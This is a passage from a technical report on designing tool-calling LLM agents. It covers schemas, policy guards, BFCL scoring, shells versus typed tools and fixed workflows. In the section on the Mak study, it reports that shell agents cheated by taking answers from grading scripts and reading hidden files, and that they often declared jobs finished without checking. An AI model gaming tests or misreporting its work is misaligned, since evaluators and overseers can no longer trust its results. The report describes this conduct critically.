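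Nguyen and colleagues argue that the filter itself is harmless. If the correct answer $Y^*$ is legal under the schema and the model has already done its reasoning, the filter changes the probability of $Y^*$ from $P(Y^*)$ to $P(Y^*)/Z^*$, where $Z^*$ is the product of the $Z_t$ values along $Y^*$. Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so the probability can only stay the same or rise, as it did for `damaged` in the table. In their experiments with open models, accuracy was equal or higher with the filter when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. Restricting the answer to plausible values, such as strings of exactly four letters, raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

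The proof is correct, but its conditions can fail. The first fails for the five-digit order number, because the correct answer isn't legal. The second fails if the filter runs while the model is still reasoning, because it can then change the reasoning as well as the answer. Such changes to the reasoning could explain part of Llama's 25-point loss.

The harm also depends on the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found negligible effects on strong models and large losses on weaker ones. It treats answer-only schemas as a separate problem because they stop the model from writing out its reasoning. In *The Format Tax*, three recent closed models lost almost nothing when asked for a specific format. The open models recovered most of their loss by reasoning freely before formatting the answer. An agent built on a current frontier model can reason before it writes a short tool call, so its loss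 is probably small. A team that runs a small open model should test it with and without format enforcement.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

Constrained decoding guarantees valid syntax, the declared types and the permitted values, as far as the engine supports these constraints. The model can still choose the wrong tool, give the wrong order number, call the tool at the wrong time, or request a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow.

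| Faulty call | What could catch it |
|---|---|
| The amount is the word "forty" | The schema |
| The reason is "broken" | The schema |
| The order exists but belongs to another customer | A check against the shop's records |
| The kettle arrived 45 days ago | A check against the shop's records |
| The customer hasn't agreed to a partial refund | A record of the customer's consent |
| The customer wanted a replacement, not a refund | Somebody or something that understands the conversation |

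Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how often agents make each kind of mistake. Their system checks every proposed call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also verify proofs. They ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench, which extends τ-bench by adding a telecom company to the shop and the airline. The system stopped 1,702 calls, some of which broke several rules. The agent lacked authority in 572 of them, usually because the customer hadn't confirmed the action or didn't own the order or account. It had skipped an earlier step, such as identifying the customer, in 411. Invalid requests, the only kind of mistake that a schema or a list of permitted tools can catch, accounted for 551. Nearly all of those came from telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own device. Only 17 of the 1,702 calls had arguments that didn't fit the tool's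 schema.

A model that can only call real tools can still choose the wrong one. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), constrained decoding removed invented function names, but without any reasoning beforehand, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose the wrong function in 24.5% of cases and a 7-billion-parameter model in 9.5%. Likewise, in a small pilot by Sigdel and Baral, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026), schemas reduced misuse of the interface but not badly chosen actions. The pilot's one local model completed no tasks with or without schemas.

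Forcing a small model to choose from a fixed list can also make it worse at declining to act. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models requests that sometimes had no suitable tool, and restricted their answers to ten tool names or "None". Compared with unrestricted answers, this improved tool selection but cut the share of correct refusals by up to 29.5 percentage points. When the smallest model had to answer in one line of English, adding the restriction raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. Lee also describes a setup in which open models stopped calling tools altogether because the grammar for their final answer did not allow the bracket that opens a tool request.

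### Names, descriptions and arguments

The model chooses a tool based mostly on text the developer wrote, which can be misleading. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often, even though the tool did the same thing. A description that exaggerates how useful `issue_refund` is could therefore lead an agent to pay refunds when a replacement would be enough.

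A tool's name often has little effect on whether a model chooses it. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) varied the names, descriptions and schemas of competing tools separately, and changing the name had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 comparisons. When the tools for a task differed only in name, so that any of them would do, four models chose the first one listed in 79% to 96% of trials. Names matter more when tools with different functions have similar names. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites Anthropic's guidance that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names.

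Overlap between tools may therefore be a bigger problem than their number. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) added unrelated tools to the context until it held 128 definitions. The accuracy of ordinary tool calls fell by only 2.3% on average across 14 models, though the test had just 31 tasks. The definitions in a long list can still fill more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads a request.

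Developers can also prevent errors by giving the model fewer arguments to fill in. Sankar and colleagues rejected 252 calls because of an argument's value, and found small edits that would have made 88 of them acceptable. In 64 of the 88, the edit sent the refund to the order's original payment method. A tool that defaulted to that payment method would probably have avoided many of these mistakes. Similarly, the kettle shop could offer a full-refund tool that takes only an order number and looks up the amount itself.

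### Moving rules into the tool

Most agents receive company policy as text in the prompt, where the model may overlook or misread it. The shop can instead write its rules into the refund function:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, reason):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer != session.customer:
        return error("This customer has no such order.")
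    if days_since(order.delivered) > 30:
        return error("The 30-day refund period has ended.")
    if amount > min(100, order.paid - order.refunded):
        return error("The amount is above the limit for this order.")
    return payments.refund(order, amount, reason)
```

The customer's identity comes from the login session, not from the model. Someone who poses as the order's owner in a message may mislead the model but can't change `session.customer`.

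Checks of this kind reduce forbidden actions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn written policies into rules that ordinary code enforces before each call. On τ²-bench, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The 66.3% figure is based on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and a more lenient reading gives 36.8%. With these checks, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, but it didn't complete fewer tasks.

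Blocking a bad call can even help the agent finish its task, because the agent can use the error to correct itself. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models on τ²-bench with and without such checks. On airline tasks, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, and pass^4 rose from 58.0% to 67.3%. The retail gains were only one to three points. Most of the airline improvement came from GPT-5.2, whose pass^4 rose from 34% to 62%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 76% to 68%. Gemini's drop is about four of the 50 airline tasks and could be due to chance.

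A guard that blocks forbidden tool calls is more useful when it explains each refusal. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbade, and guarded agents carried out none. When the guard returned only a notice that the call hadn't run, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also returned the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which isn't a statistically significant drop from 72.7%, and the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719.

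Some rules depend on what the customer said, and a function that receives only its arguments can't check them. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two thirds of the airline requirements concern procedure, such as getting consent or looking something up first. In its tests, automatically written guards that received only each call's arguments raised pass^4 by 6 points for GPT 5.4 but lowered it by 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly by blocking legitimate changes. When a second model read the whole conversation and checked each change, pass^4 rose by 12, 6 and 12 points respectively, although several of the gains for individual models could be due to chance. A second model can also make mistakes, and it takes time. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this design, their simulations took 74% longer.

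The shop could avoid the second model by recording consent as data. The customer would press a button labeled "Refund $40 for order K-4821", and the function would accept that confirmation once, only for that refund. Sankar and colleagues' system works this way, although in their experiments a language model replaced the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

Code also enforces bad rules without exception. In one of Yu and colleagues' first drafts, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The blocked tools included the two that the agent needed to identify the customer. Another rule refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in conversations that had ended successfully. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. A shop should therefore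 replay any new rule against records of successful conversations before enforcing it.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil (2025) describes the benchmark as the de facto standard for testing tool calls. For single requests, the model receives function definitions and a question, and the scorer compares its call with a reference answer. The scorer first parses the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026). The order of the arguments therefore doesn't affect the result, but the text "40" in place of the number 40 counts as an error.

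*Live API-Bench* (2025) uses the leaderboard's analysis script to sort failures into categories. Constrained decoding can prevent some of these errors, such as invented function names and missing or extra arguments, but not others, such as choosing the wrong function from the list or giving an argument of the right type with the wrong value.

The current version, BFCL v4, dates from July 2025 and tests much more than single calls. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, an independent tracker, lists the weights as 40% for web search and memory tasks, 30% for multi-turn conversations, and 10% each for expert-written requests, requests from real users, and cases where no function fits. In some conversations, according to *bfcl guide*, the user leaves out a required argument, and the model should ask for it instead of inventing a value. The tracker's best score among 56 model variants was 77.5 at the end of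 October 2026.

*Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can be close to perfect on the expert-written single-call requests and still fail the conversations. Differences between models on single calls are also hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on 309 single-turn tasks from BFCL v4, using their own text comparison instead of the official scorer. Accuracy with ordinary tool calls ranged from 66.7% to 86.4%. GPT-4o (November 2024) scored 81.9%, while the much newer GPT-5.6-Sol scored 72.2%. The newer model is unlikely to be a worse agent, so the test may partly reward matching the form of the reference answers.

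The official scoring also has faults. Experts who reviewed 200 BFCL v4 results for *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) disagreed with 40 of the verdicts. In multi-turn tasks, the scorer sometimes marked an agent as failing because the simulated system didn't end in exactly the expected state, whether or not the user had got what they asked for.

The kettle shop also needs to know whether an agent follows its refund policy and acts only for the customer who has logged in, but none of BFCL's five parts tests either. BFCL's score is an average, so it doesn't show how consistently an agent performs or how serious its mistakes are.

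## Do agents work better with typed tools, programs or a shell?

Typed tools are easier to check than shell commands, but they limit an agent to the actions its developers thought of. In the fullest comparison so far, current models completed much more office and coding work with a shell alone than with typed tools alone. Much of that lead probably came from jobs the typed tools couldn't do, so it may be far smaller where the tools cover the whole job.

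### From CodeAct to mini-SWE-agent

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, in which every action is Python code. If the code fails, the model receives the error message and can correct its mistake. The code can use existing software packages as well as approved tools, so CodeAct is closer to a shell than to programmatic tool calling.

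The researchers compared Python, JSON and plain text for calling tools. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of 17 models. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python and 52.4% with JSON, and Python took about two fewer turns per task. On requests that needed only one call, where loops and variables don't help, the same model did better with JSON (82.7% against 76.7%). Python's advantage for GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to have come from combining calls, not from being easier for the model to write.

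A plain shell at first did badly for fixing software bugs. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that models need an interface designed for them, just as human programmers benefit from a good code editor. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a few simple commands for searching, viewing and editing code, and still let it use ordinary shell commands. The viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time, and the editor rejected changes that broke the syntax. The agent fixed 18.0% of 300 real bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11.0% for the same model with only a shell.

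A badly designed command could be worse than none. When SWE-agent's search command showed its results one at a time, the model tended to page through all of them, and the success rate was 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no special search command.

In 2025 the same group went back to using a shell. The package page for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* describes an agent that has only one tool, the bash shell, and doesn't need the model's tool-calling interface. SWE-bench uses this agent to compare language models on equal terms.

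Newer coding agents seem to lose little without their special tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Patel et al., 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with their usual tools, with only a shell, and with only code execution. The code-only restriction changed pass rates by less than three points. It clearly affected the cost of running Codex but not that of Claude Code. The restriction on Codex was only an instruction in the prompt, but Codex mostly obeyed, using its file-editing tool 344 times in the normal runs and 7 times when told to use only the shell.

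Many older coding agents had few specialized tools. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) traced five agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*. Most relied on simple bash scripts, and many had no debugger or program-analysis tools. The agents often failed to reproduce the bug they were fixing or to run the relevant tests. Ceka and colleagues recommend richer tools, but they didn't test whether these would help.

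### Five interfaces, the same tasks

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks through five tool interfaces. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, kept the task text, the basic instructions and the stopping rules the same. The interfaces were:

- typed tools only
- programmatic tool calling, with Python programs that could act only through the typed tools
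- a shell only
- a shell and the typed tools
- a shell and a folder where the agent could save tools it had written, for use in later tasks

The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, where an agent uses chat, file storage, a code repository and a project tracker, and can ask questions of colleagues played by GPT-5. One task is to screen CVs against hiring requirements in the company chat. Mak and colleagues used 174 of these tasks and 60 typed tools. Programs checked which stages of each task the agent had completed. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, with tasks such as reviewing a contract or calculating a valuation in a spreadsheet. It supplied 480 tasks and 20 typed tools, and a language model graded the results against a list of criteria.

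The table gives average scores in per cent, with credit for partly completed tasks.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs over typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
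| Shell and saved tools | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

Mak and colleagues also compared the interfaces task by task, counting every task equally. The shell beat typed tools by 24.6 percentage points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and by 6.2 points on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). It used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. For Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, switching from typed tools to the shell cut the average cost of a task from $1.20 to $0.37 and raised the share of tasks completed in full from 24.1% to 50.6%. In 960 comparisons on APEX-Agents, the shell scored higher in 220, lower in 144 and the same in the rest.

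Adding typed tools to the shell brought no detectable gain. The difference was −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany (−3.0 to 1.9) and −0.2 on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to 1.9), so an average benefit of more than about two points is unlikely. In 2024, SWE-agent's extra commands raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by seven points. Models have since become much better at using a shell, which may explain the different results, but the two studies also used different tasks and tools. When agents could save tools they had written, they saved 75 and reused 42 in later tasks, but scored no higher than with a plain shell.

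Individual shell calls reported success about as often as typed calls, with rates of 92.1% and 93.3% on TheAgentCompany and 91.1% and 90.9% on APEX-Agents. Programs that called typed tools did worse, at 65.2% on TheAgentCompany and 86.2% on APEX-Agents. These rates account only for visible failures.

The interfaces also led to different kinds of failure. Mak and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs by cause. On TheAgentCompany, agents with typed tools mostly left work incomplete or ran into access problems. Agents with a shell most often declared a job finished without checking it. When agents wrote programs over typed tools, an unusually large share of failures came from final messages that were cut off. The shell agents failed less often, but their failures may be harder to catch, because a job wrongly reported as done is usually harder to notice than a half-finished one.

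On APEX-Agents, agents failed in much the same ways with every interface. They overlooked requirements, misapplied professional rules, or gave wrong numbers or formats. A shell can't help an agent that has misunderstood an accounting rule, which may be why the gain was smaller on this benchmark. Interface choice mattered least in corporate law and most in software engineering.

### Was it a fair comparison?

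TheAgentCompany has no typed tools of its own, so Mak and colleagues wrote all 60. These tools let an agent commit code, edit issues, send messages and create spreadsheets, but not run a program. An agent with only these tools could write and save a script but couldn't test it. This alone could explain much of the gap in software engineering.

On APEX-Agents, where the typed tools came with the benchmark, the shell's lead was only a quarter as large. Those tools couldn't run code either, because the researchers used the benchmark's code-execution server as the shell. The shell beat both catalogues of typed tools, but a catalogue with a tool for running tests might do considerably better.

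The study also measured only average success. Its 348 comparisons on TheAgentCompany are 174 tasks multiplied by two models, so each model apparently tried each task once per interface, which is not enough to estimate pass^k. One attempt also can't show whether a shell makes an agent less consistent, by offering many more routes to the same goal, or more consistent, by letting it recover from more errors.

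During development, agents with a shell also found ways to cheat. Some took answers from grading scripts in TheAgentCompany's public code repository. Others read the files containing the simulated colleagues' information instead of asking the colleagues. Mak and colleagues blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report, so these tricks don't explain the scores, although agents may have found others that nobody noticed. An agent that takes answers from a grading script could also read a confidential file at work if that were the quickest way to finish. A later section covers sandboxes, which are meant to prevent this.

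### Programs against separate calls

Anthropic began offering programmatic tool calling to developers in November 2025 (*Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*), and OpenAI has since added its own version.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel and colleagues also gave their 309 Berkeley requests to the same 14 models with programs in place of JSON calls. Each model wrote a single Python script that called the same functions. Programs matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14, and the largest gain was 10.6 points, for both GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. GPT-5.6-Sol had scored below the much older GPT-4o with JSON calls, but with programs it scored 82.8% to GPT-4o's 55.0%.

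GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored about 20 to 27 points lower with programs because they wrote a backslash followed by the letter n where the script needed a line break, so Python rejected it. They pull the average for programs across all 14 models down to 77.0%, slightly below the 78.6% for JSON calls. Without these three models, programs lead by about four points. The harness also stopped after the first script, whereas in a normal agent loop the model would see the error message and could try again.

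Programs did better than JSON calls when a request needed many calls at once. On 32 requests needing 7 to 48 calls each, GPT-5 made every call for 71.9% of requests with JSON and 96.9% with a program. Its JSON accuracy fell once a request needed more than 13 calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could make 70 JSON calls in one response, but at 72 it left some out in a quarter of the tests, and at 100 it never made them all. With a program it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 either way, so the limit depends on the model. An agent using JSON calls to refund 100 customers could therefore skip some without any tool reporting an error.

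These tests didn't measure whether a model could handle real results, because the functions returned only the arguments they received. One request was to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The circumference function returned the radius, so the model's script had to calculate the circumference itself. On chains of 12 or more calls, programs were 18.8 points more accurate than JSON, but the model could write the whole chain in advance. In a real shop, the next step may depend on whether an order exists or a payment has failed.

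### Why the two studies disagree about programs

In the tests by Mak and colleagues, programs over typed tools beat separate typed calls by 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany (0.8 to 6.2). On APEX-Agents, programs scored 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (−3.9 to 0.9). Patel's results were more favorable to programs, but the two studies conflict less than it seems. Opus 4.8, the only model in both, scored exactly the same with programs as with JSON calls in Patel's test. Patel and colleagues also didn't test direct shell use, which beat programs in Mak's study.

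The main difference is that real services return errors and unexpected data, and one failed step may make a whole program fail. Programs in Mak's study typically made about two typed calls each. If each of those calls had succeeded as often as an ordinary typed call, about 87% of programs would have run without an error on TheAgentCompany and 83% on APEX-Agents. The actual figures were 65.2% and 86.2%. Combining calls is therefore enough to explain the failures on APEX-Agents, but not those on TheAgentCompany. Mak and colleagues suggest that models had trouble coordinating calls and handling failures inside a program. Patel's test functions couldn't reveal that problem because they never returned a real failure.

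Programs that make only two calls also gain little from loops. In Patel's tests, the clearest advantages appeared with a dozen or more calls. A shop that handles one refund at a time will probably gain less from programs than a shop that processes a recall.

### Combining steps and saving context

The ability to combine several operations in one action seems to explain only a small part of the shell's lead. In Mak's tests on TheAgentCompany, a typical shell call contained four commands, and 94% of calls used some feature for combining or structuring them. But programs over typed tools can also combine operations, and they scored only 3.5 points higher than separate calls to the same tools. The shell scored another 21.2 points higher than programs (17.0 to 25.5). On APEX-Agents, programs gained nothing over separate calls, and the shell was 7.7 points ahead of programs. This estimate is rough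 because the programs' frequent errors may have hidden some of the benefit of combining operations.

Programs and shells can also keep intermediate data, such as the records of forty kettle orders, out of the model's context, which saves money by reducing token use. On TheAgentCompany, using programs instead of separate typed calls cut Opus 4.8's token use per task from 945,000 to 406,000 and GPT-5.5's from 465,000 to 242,000.

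The effect on success is less clear. GPT-5.5 used half as many tokens on those tasks, but its score didn't change. Anthropic's documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports better results on two benchmarks of multi-step web research. Web pages contain a lot of irrelevant text, so filtering them before the model reads them may help more than filtering a few short database records.

### Familiar formats

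Models may also do better with a shell because they have seen so many shell commands and programs in training. In the CodeAct experiments, open models handled single calls poorly in JSON, while several closed models did best with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the closed models' makers had trained them specifically to write JSON calls. But a model that handles JSON well can still fail to format a simple script, as the line-break errors in Patel's study show.

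These habits can be very specific. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) analysed 154,000 runs by coding agents. GPT models preferred to edit files with a patch command in a particular format. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but better with a separate tool for each. Gupta and colleagues regard such preferences as by-products of training and advise developers to adapt the harness to them. Their own harness, which needed only small adjustments for each family of models, matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases.

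*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) isolated the effect of format by giving agents the same actions either as named tools in the style of MCP or as written commands. The commands looked like a shell, but agents could use only those on an approved list. Neither format was consistently better across six models and three simulated environments. For example, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with tools in a household game, but 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with tools in an online shop.

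A missing function can't explain that 36.6-point gap, so format itself matters. The effect may be smaller for frontier models, because Shi and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive ones. They also found a partial remedy, in which the model first chose an action and then, if it wrote the call incorrectly, had to fix the call without changing the action. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised scores in all six combinations of environment and format, by up to 9.0 points.

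The rest of the harness may matter more than whether the agent uses typed tools or a shell. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with a command line across seven harnesses and five models, and found that the choice of harness made a bigger difference than the choice of interface. It used only one software task, so the result may not hold for other work.

### Missing functions

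The best-supported explanation is that catalogues of typed tools often lack something the agent needs. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared a shell with ready-made MCP tools on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (accounts and stock). The researchers, who work for ServiceNow, tested four frontier models, and the shell led by 35 to 40 points with each.

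In one example, the task was to order an iPad. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The agent with a shell made several mistakes, including badly formed requests and wrong addresses, but it worked around them and placed the order.

GPT-5.4 came closer to its shell results with a few general tools than with many narrow ones. ServiceNow's MCP server offered 83 tools, most of them narrow, and GPT-5.4 completed 18.5% of the tasks with them, compared with 77.0% with a shell. ERPNext's server offered only seven tools, but they could create, read, update and delete any type of record. GPT-5.4 completed 62.8% of the tasks with them, compared with 70.0% with a shell.

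Bechard and colleagues then gave an agent a single typed tool that could send any request to a system's programming interface (API), which closed nearly all of the gap. The agent needed full access to the API more than it needed a command line. In a sample of the shell agent's runs on ServiceNow, 97.3% of its calls were web requests to that API.

The large gaps in this study are unlikely to come from run-to-run variation. The researchers repeated the whole test three times for two combinations of model and system, and the standard deviation of average success was only about 0.5 to 2.2 points. The agents may still have been inconsistent on individual tasks. The automatic checks looked only for the requested result, not for unwanted changes, but the researchers separately reviewed every request that changed data and found that unintended changes were rare.

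A shell can lack functions too. ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user, but this depends on information stored in the browser. The shell agent sent a request that looked correct and got a success response, but nothing had changed. It failed every task of this kind, while an agent with a browser needed two clicks.

Typed tools can beat browsing when the catalogue contains the right ones. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gave an agent exactly the tools each task required. That agent beat a CodeAct agent with a text-based browser by 13.8 points and cost 54% less per task. The result does not show that typed tools can beat a shell with access to the same APIs. A real agent would also have to find the right tools itself, which the section on MCP discusses.

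The kettle shop's four typed tools already cover ordinary refunds, so a shell would probably add little there. The shop could record each request the agent can't complete and, when the same gap keeps appearing, add a tool for it, such as one that looks up why a payment bounced. A general tool that accepts any request to the payment system would fill every gap at once, but its schema couldn't limit the agent to valid refunds of at most $100. The shop would have to enforce that limit in the payment system itself.

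## Should code or the model choose the next step?

An agent with all the tools it needs can still use them in the wrong order, skip one or stop too early. A workflow prevents these mistakes by fixing the steps in code, but then the model can't change course when a case doesn't fit. In experiments that used the same model for both approaches, each approach did better in some cases. Fixed steps did much better in one engineering study where they also included expert guidance, while agents did better at repairing broken code, where each error message changes what to do next. In two comparisons that included both weak and strong models, the choice between fixed and model-chosen steps mattered least for the strongest models.

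### Workflow patterns for a refund

Anthropic's 2024 essay describes five workflow patterns, and the kettle shop could use any of them.

Chaining passes the output of one model call to the next. For example, one call extracts the order number and the complaint from a customer's message, code checks that the order exists, and a second call drafts the reply. Each call handles a simpler task than a single call doing everything would, but the customer waits longer.

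Routing first sorts each message by type, then sends it to a process with its own prompt and tools. For example, refund requests go to one process and technical questions to another. This works only if the sorting is accurate, since a refund request that the model labels as a technical question gets the wrong prompt and tools.

The shop could run calls in parallel. One call could judge a photo of the crack while another screens the message for prompt injection. Or three calls could judge the same photo, with code taking the majority verdict.

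An orchestrator is a model that divides a job among other model calls, known as workers, and combines their results. For the café owner with forty orders, it might give one worker the delivery records and another the earlier refunds. The orchestrator chooses the subtasks after seeing the request, so the model makes part of the plan.

In a generator-evaluator loop, the generator drafts a reply, the evaluator compares it with the refund policy, and the generator revises it until it passes or the loop reaches a limit. The limit matters because an evaluator can keep finding minor faults after quality has stopped improving, according to Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026). The guide recommends using an ordinary program wherever one can do the check.

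A state machine leaves the model more freedom. The harness tracks which stage a case has reached and offers only the tools that belong to that stage:

| State | Tools the model may call | What moves the case on |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order | `find_orders`, `get_order`, `send_reply` | The model picks an order that belongs to the customer |
| Agree the refund | `get_order`, `send_reply` | The customer confirms the amount |
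| Pay | `issue_refund` | The payment system reports success |
| Close | `send_reply` | The model sends the final reply |

The model can ask any number of questions before the payment, but it can't pay until the customer has confirmed, and it can still pick the wrong kettle. The shop also needs a way out of every state, such as a transfer to staff, or an unusual case will get stuck.

Real coding agents often mix these approaches. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. In nine of them, the model chooses the tools and directs the search throughout. AutoCodeRover separates searching the code from writing a fix, with different tools for each. Prometheus uses a state machine. The model chooses tools within each stage, and code determines when to move on, for example by checking whether the agent has reproduced the bug. Eleven of the 13 agents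 combine several kinds of loop. Rombaut did not measure performance, so the survey doesn't show whether state machines make agents more reliable.

### How errors compound

The usual argument for fixed steps and checks starts from how the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If a job has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole job succeeds with probability $p^n$. With 100 steps at 99% each, that is $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses the general form, in which each step has its own reliability and the workflow's reliability is the product.

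Now add a check after every step. It catches a share $c$ of errors, never rejects a correct step, and allows one retry. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, get caught and succeed at the second:

$$q = p + (1-p)\,c\,p.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, this gives $q = 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.9989$, and $q^{100} \approx 90\%$. The result depends heavily on the quality of the check:

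| Check after each step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Catches 90% of errors, one retry | 90% |
| Catches 90% of errors, unlimited retries | 90% |
| Catches 99% of errors, one retry | 98% |
| Catches 90% of errors but also rejects 5% of correct steps, one retry | 64% |

Unlimited retries barely help because most of the remaining failures are errors that the check doesn't detect. False alarms can also cause many runs to fail. The last row assumes that the system gives up after a second rejection, and two wrong rejections in a row become fairly likely over 100 steps.

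Real errors are not independent, however. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Gap* that multiplying step accuracies underestimates the reliability of the whole job when steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the model misreads one customer in a hundred, gets every step wrong for that customer, and makes no other mistakes. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole job. Correlation also makes checks less useful, because a retry may repeat the misreading and an evaluator that uses the same model may share it. In other cases, multiplying overestimates reliability, because a mistake stays in the agent's context and makes later mistakes more likely.

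Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, which $p^n$ does not account for. *CAX-Agent* (2026) tested three ways of handling errors in scripts for engineering simulations: no recovery, rule-based patches, and repair by the model. It reports that 92.7% of runs finished with model repair, and that human raters scored those results 0.42 points higher, out of 4, than results with rule-based patches. Rule-based patches beat no recovery on the study's overall score, but not clearly on the human ratings of the finished task. The 37% figure is therefore not a forecast for a 100-step agent. The calculation is more useful for showing that effort should go into catching more errors without rejecting good work.

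### Fixed steps against model-chosen steps

Agentless, a bug-fixing system from 2024, was the first prominent case for fixed steps in coding. As Rombaut describes it, Agentless runs a pipeline of ten scripts with no feedback between stages. It finds the relevant code, has the model write many candidate fixes independently (about 40 in the original paper), and selects one by majority vote. With GPT-4o, it scored 38.8% on SWE-bench, compared with 23.2% for SWE-agent, according to figures that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected from different sources. Some of that lead may come from the number of candidates rather than the fixed order.

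With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, three agents that choose their own steps scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. One of them, the shell-only mini-SWE-agent, scored 76.8% with about 100 lines of Python. A simple loop now works well for fixing bugs, though these figures don't show how a fixed pipeline would do with the same models.

*HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches more directly, on 52 tasks in nanophotonics, the design of tiny structures that steer light. In the fixed workflow, the model wrote a design, which code then validated and simulated. The model revised the design using the results, for up to five rounds. An autonomous agent had to use the same simulation interface but could also read files, keep notes and choose its intermediate steps. A third version wrote its own simulation code. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over three groups of tasks.

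| Model | Fixed workflow | Agent, same interface | Agent writing its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 11.6 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5 | 37.0 | 33.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.1 | 68.9 | 79.8 |

With the same interface, the fixed workflow did much better than the agent with the older Gemini models and equally well with the two strongest models. The agents' extra failures came mostly from managing the job. Across all five models, 38 agent runs failed because of a missing or invalid result, compared with 4 workflow runs, and 25 failed because of a wrong setup, compared with 9. The workflow also used far fewer tokens. With Sonnet 4.6, it used about 314,000 per task, compared with 1.5 million for the agent with the same interface. Each model attempted each task only once and also wrote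 the program that graded its own designs, so differences of a few points mean little.

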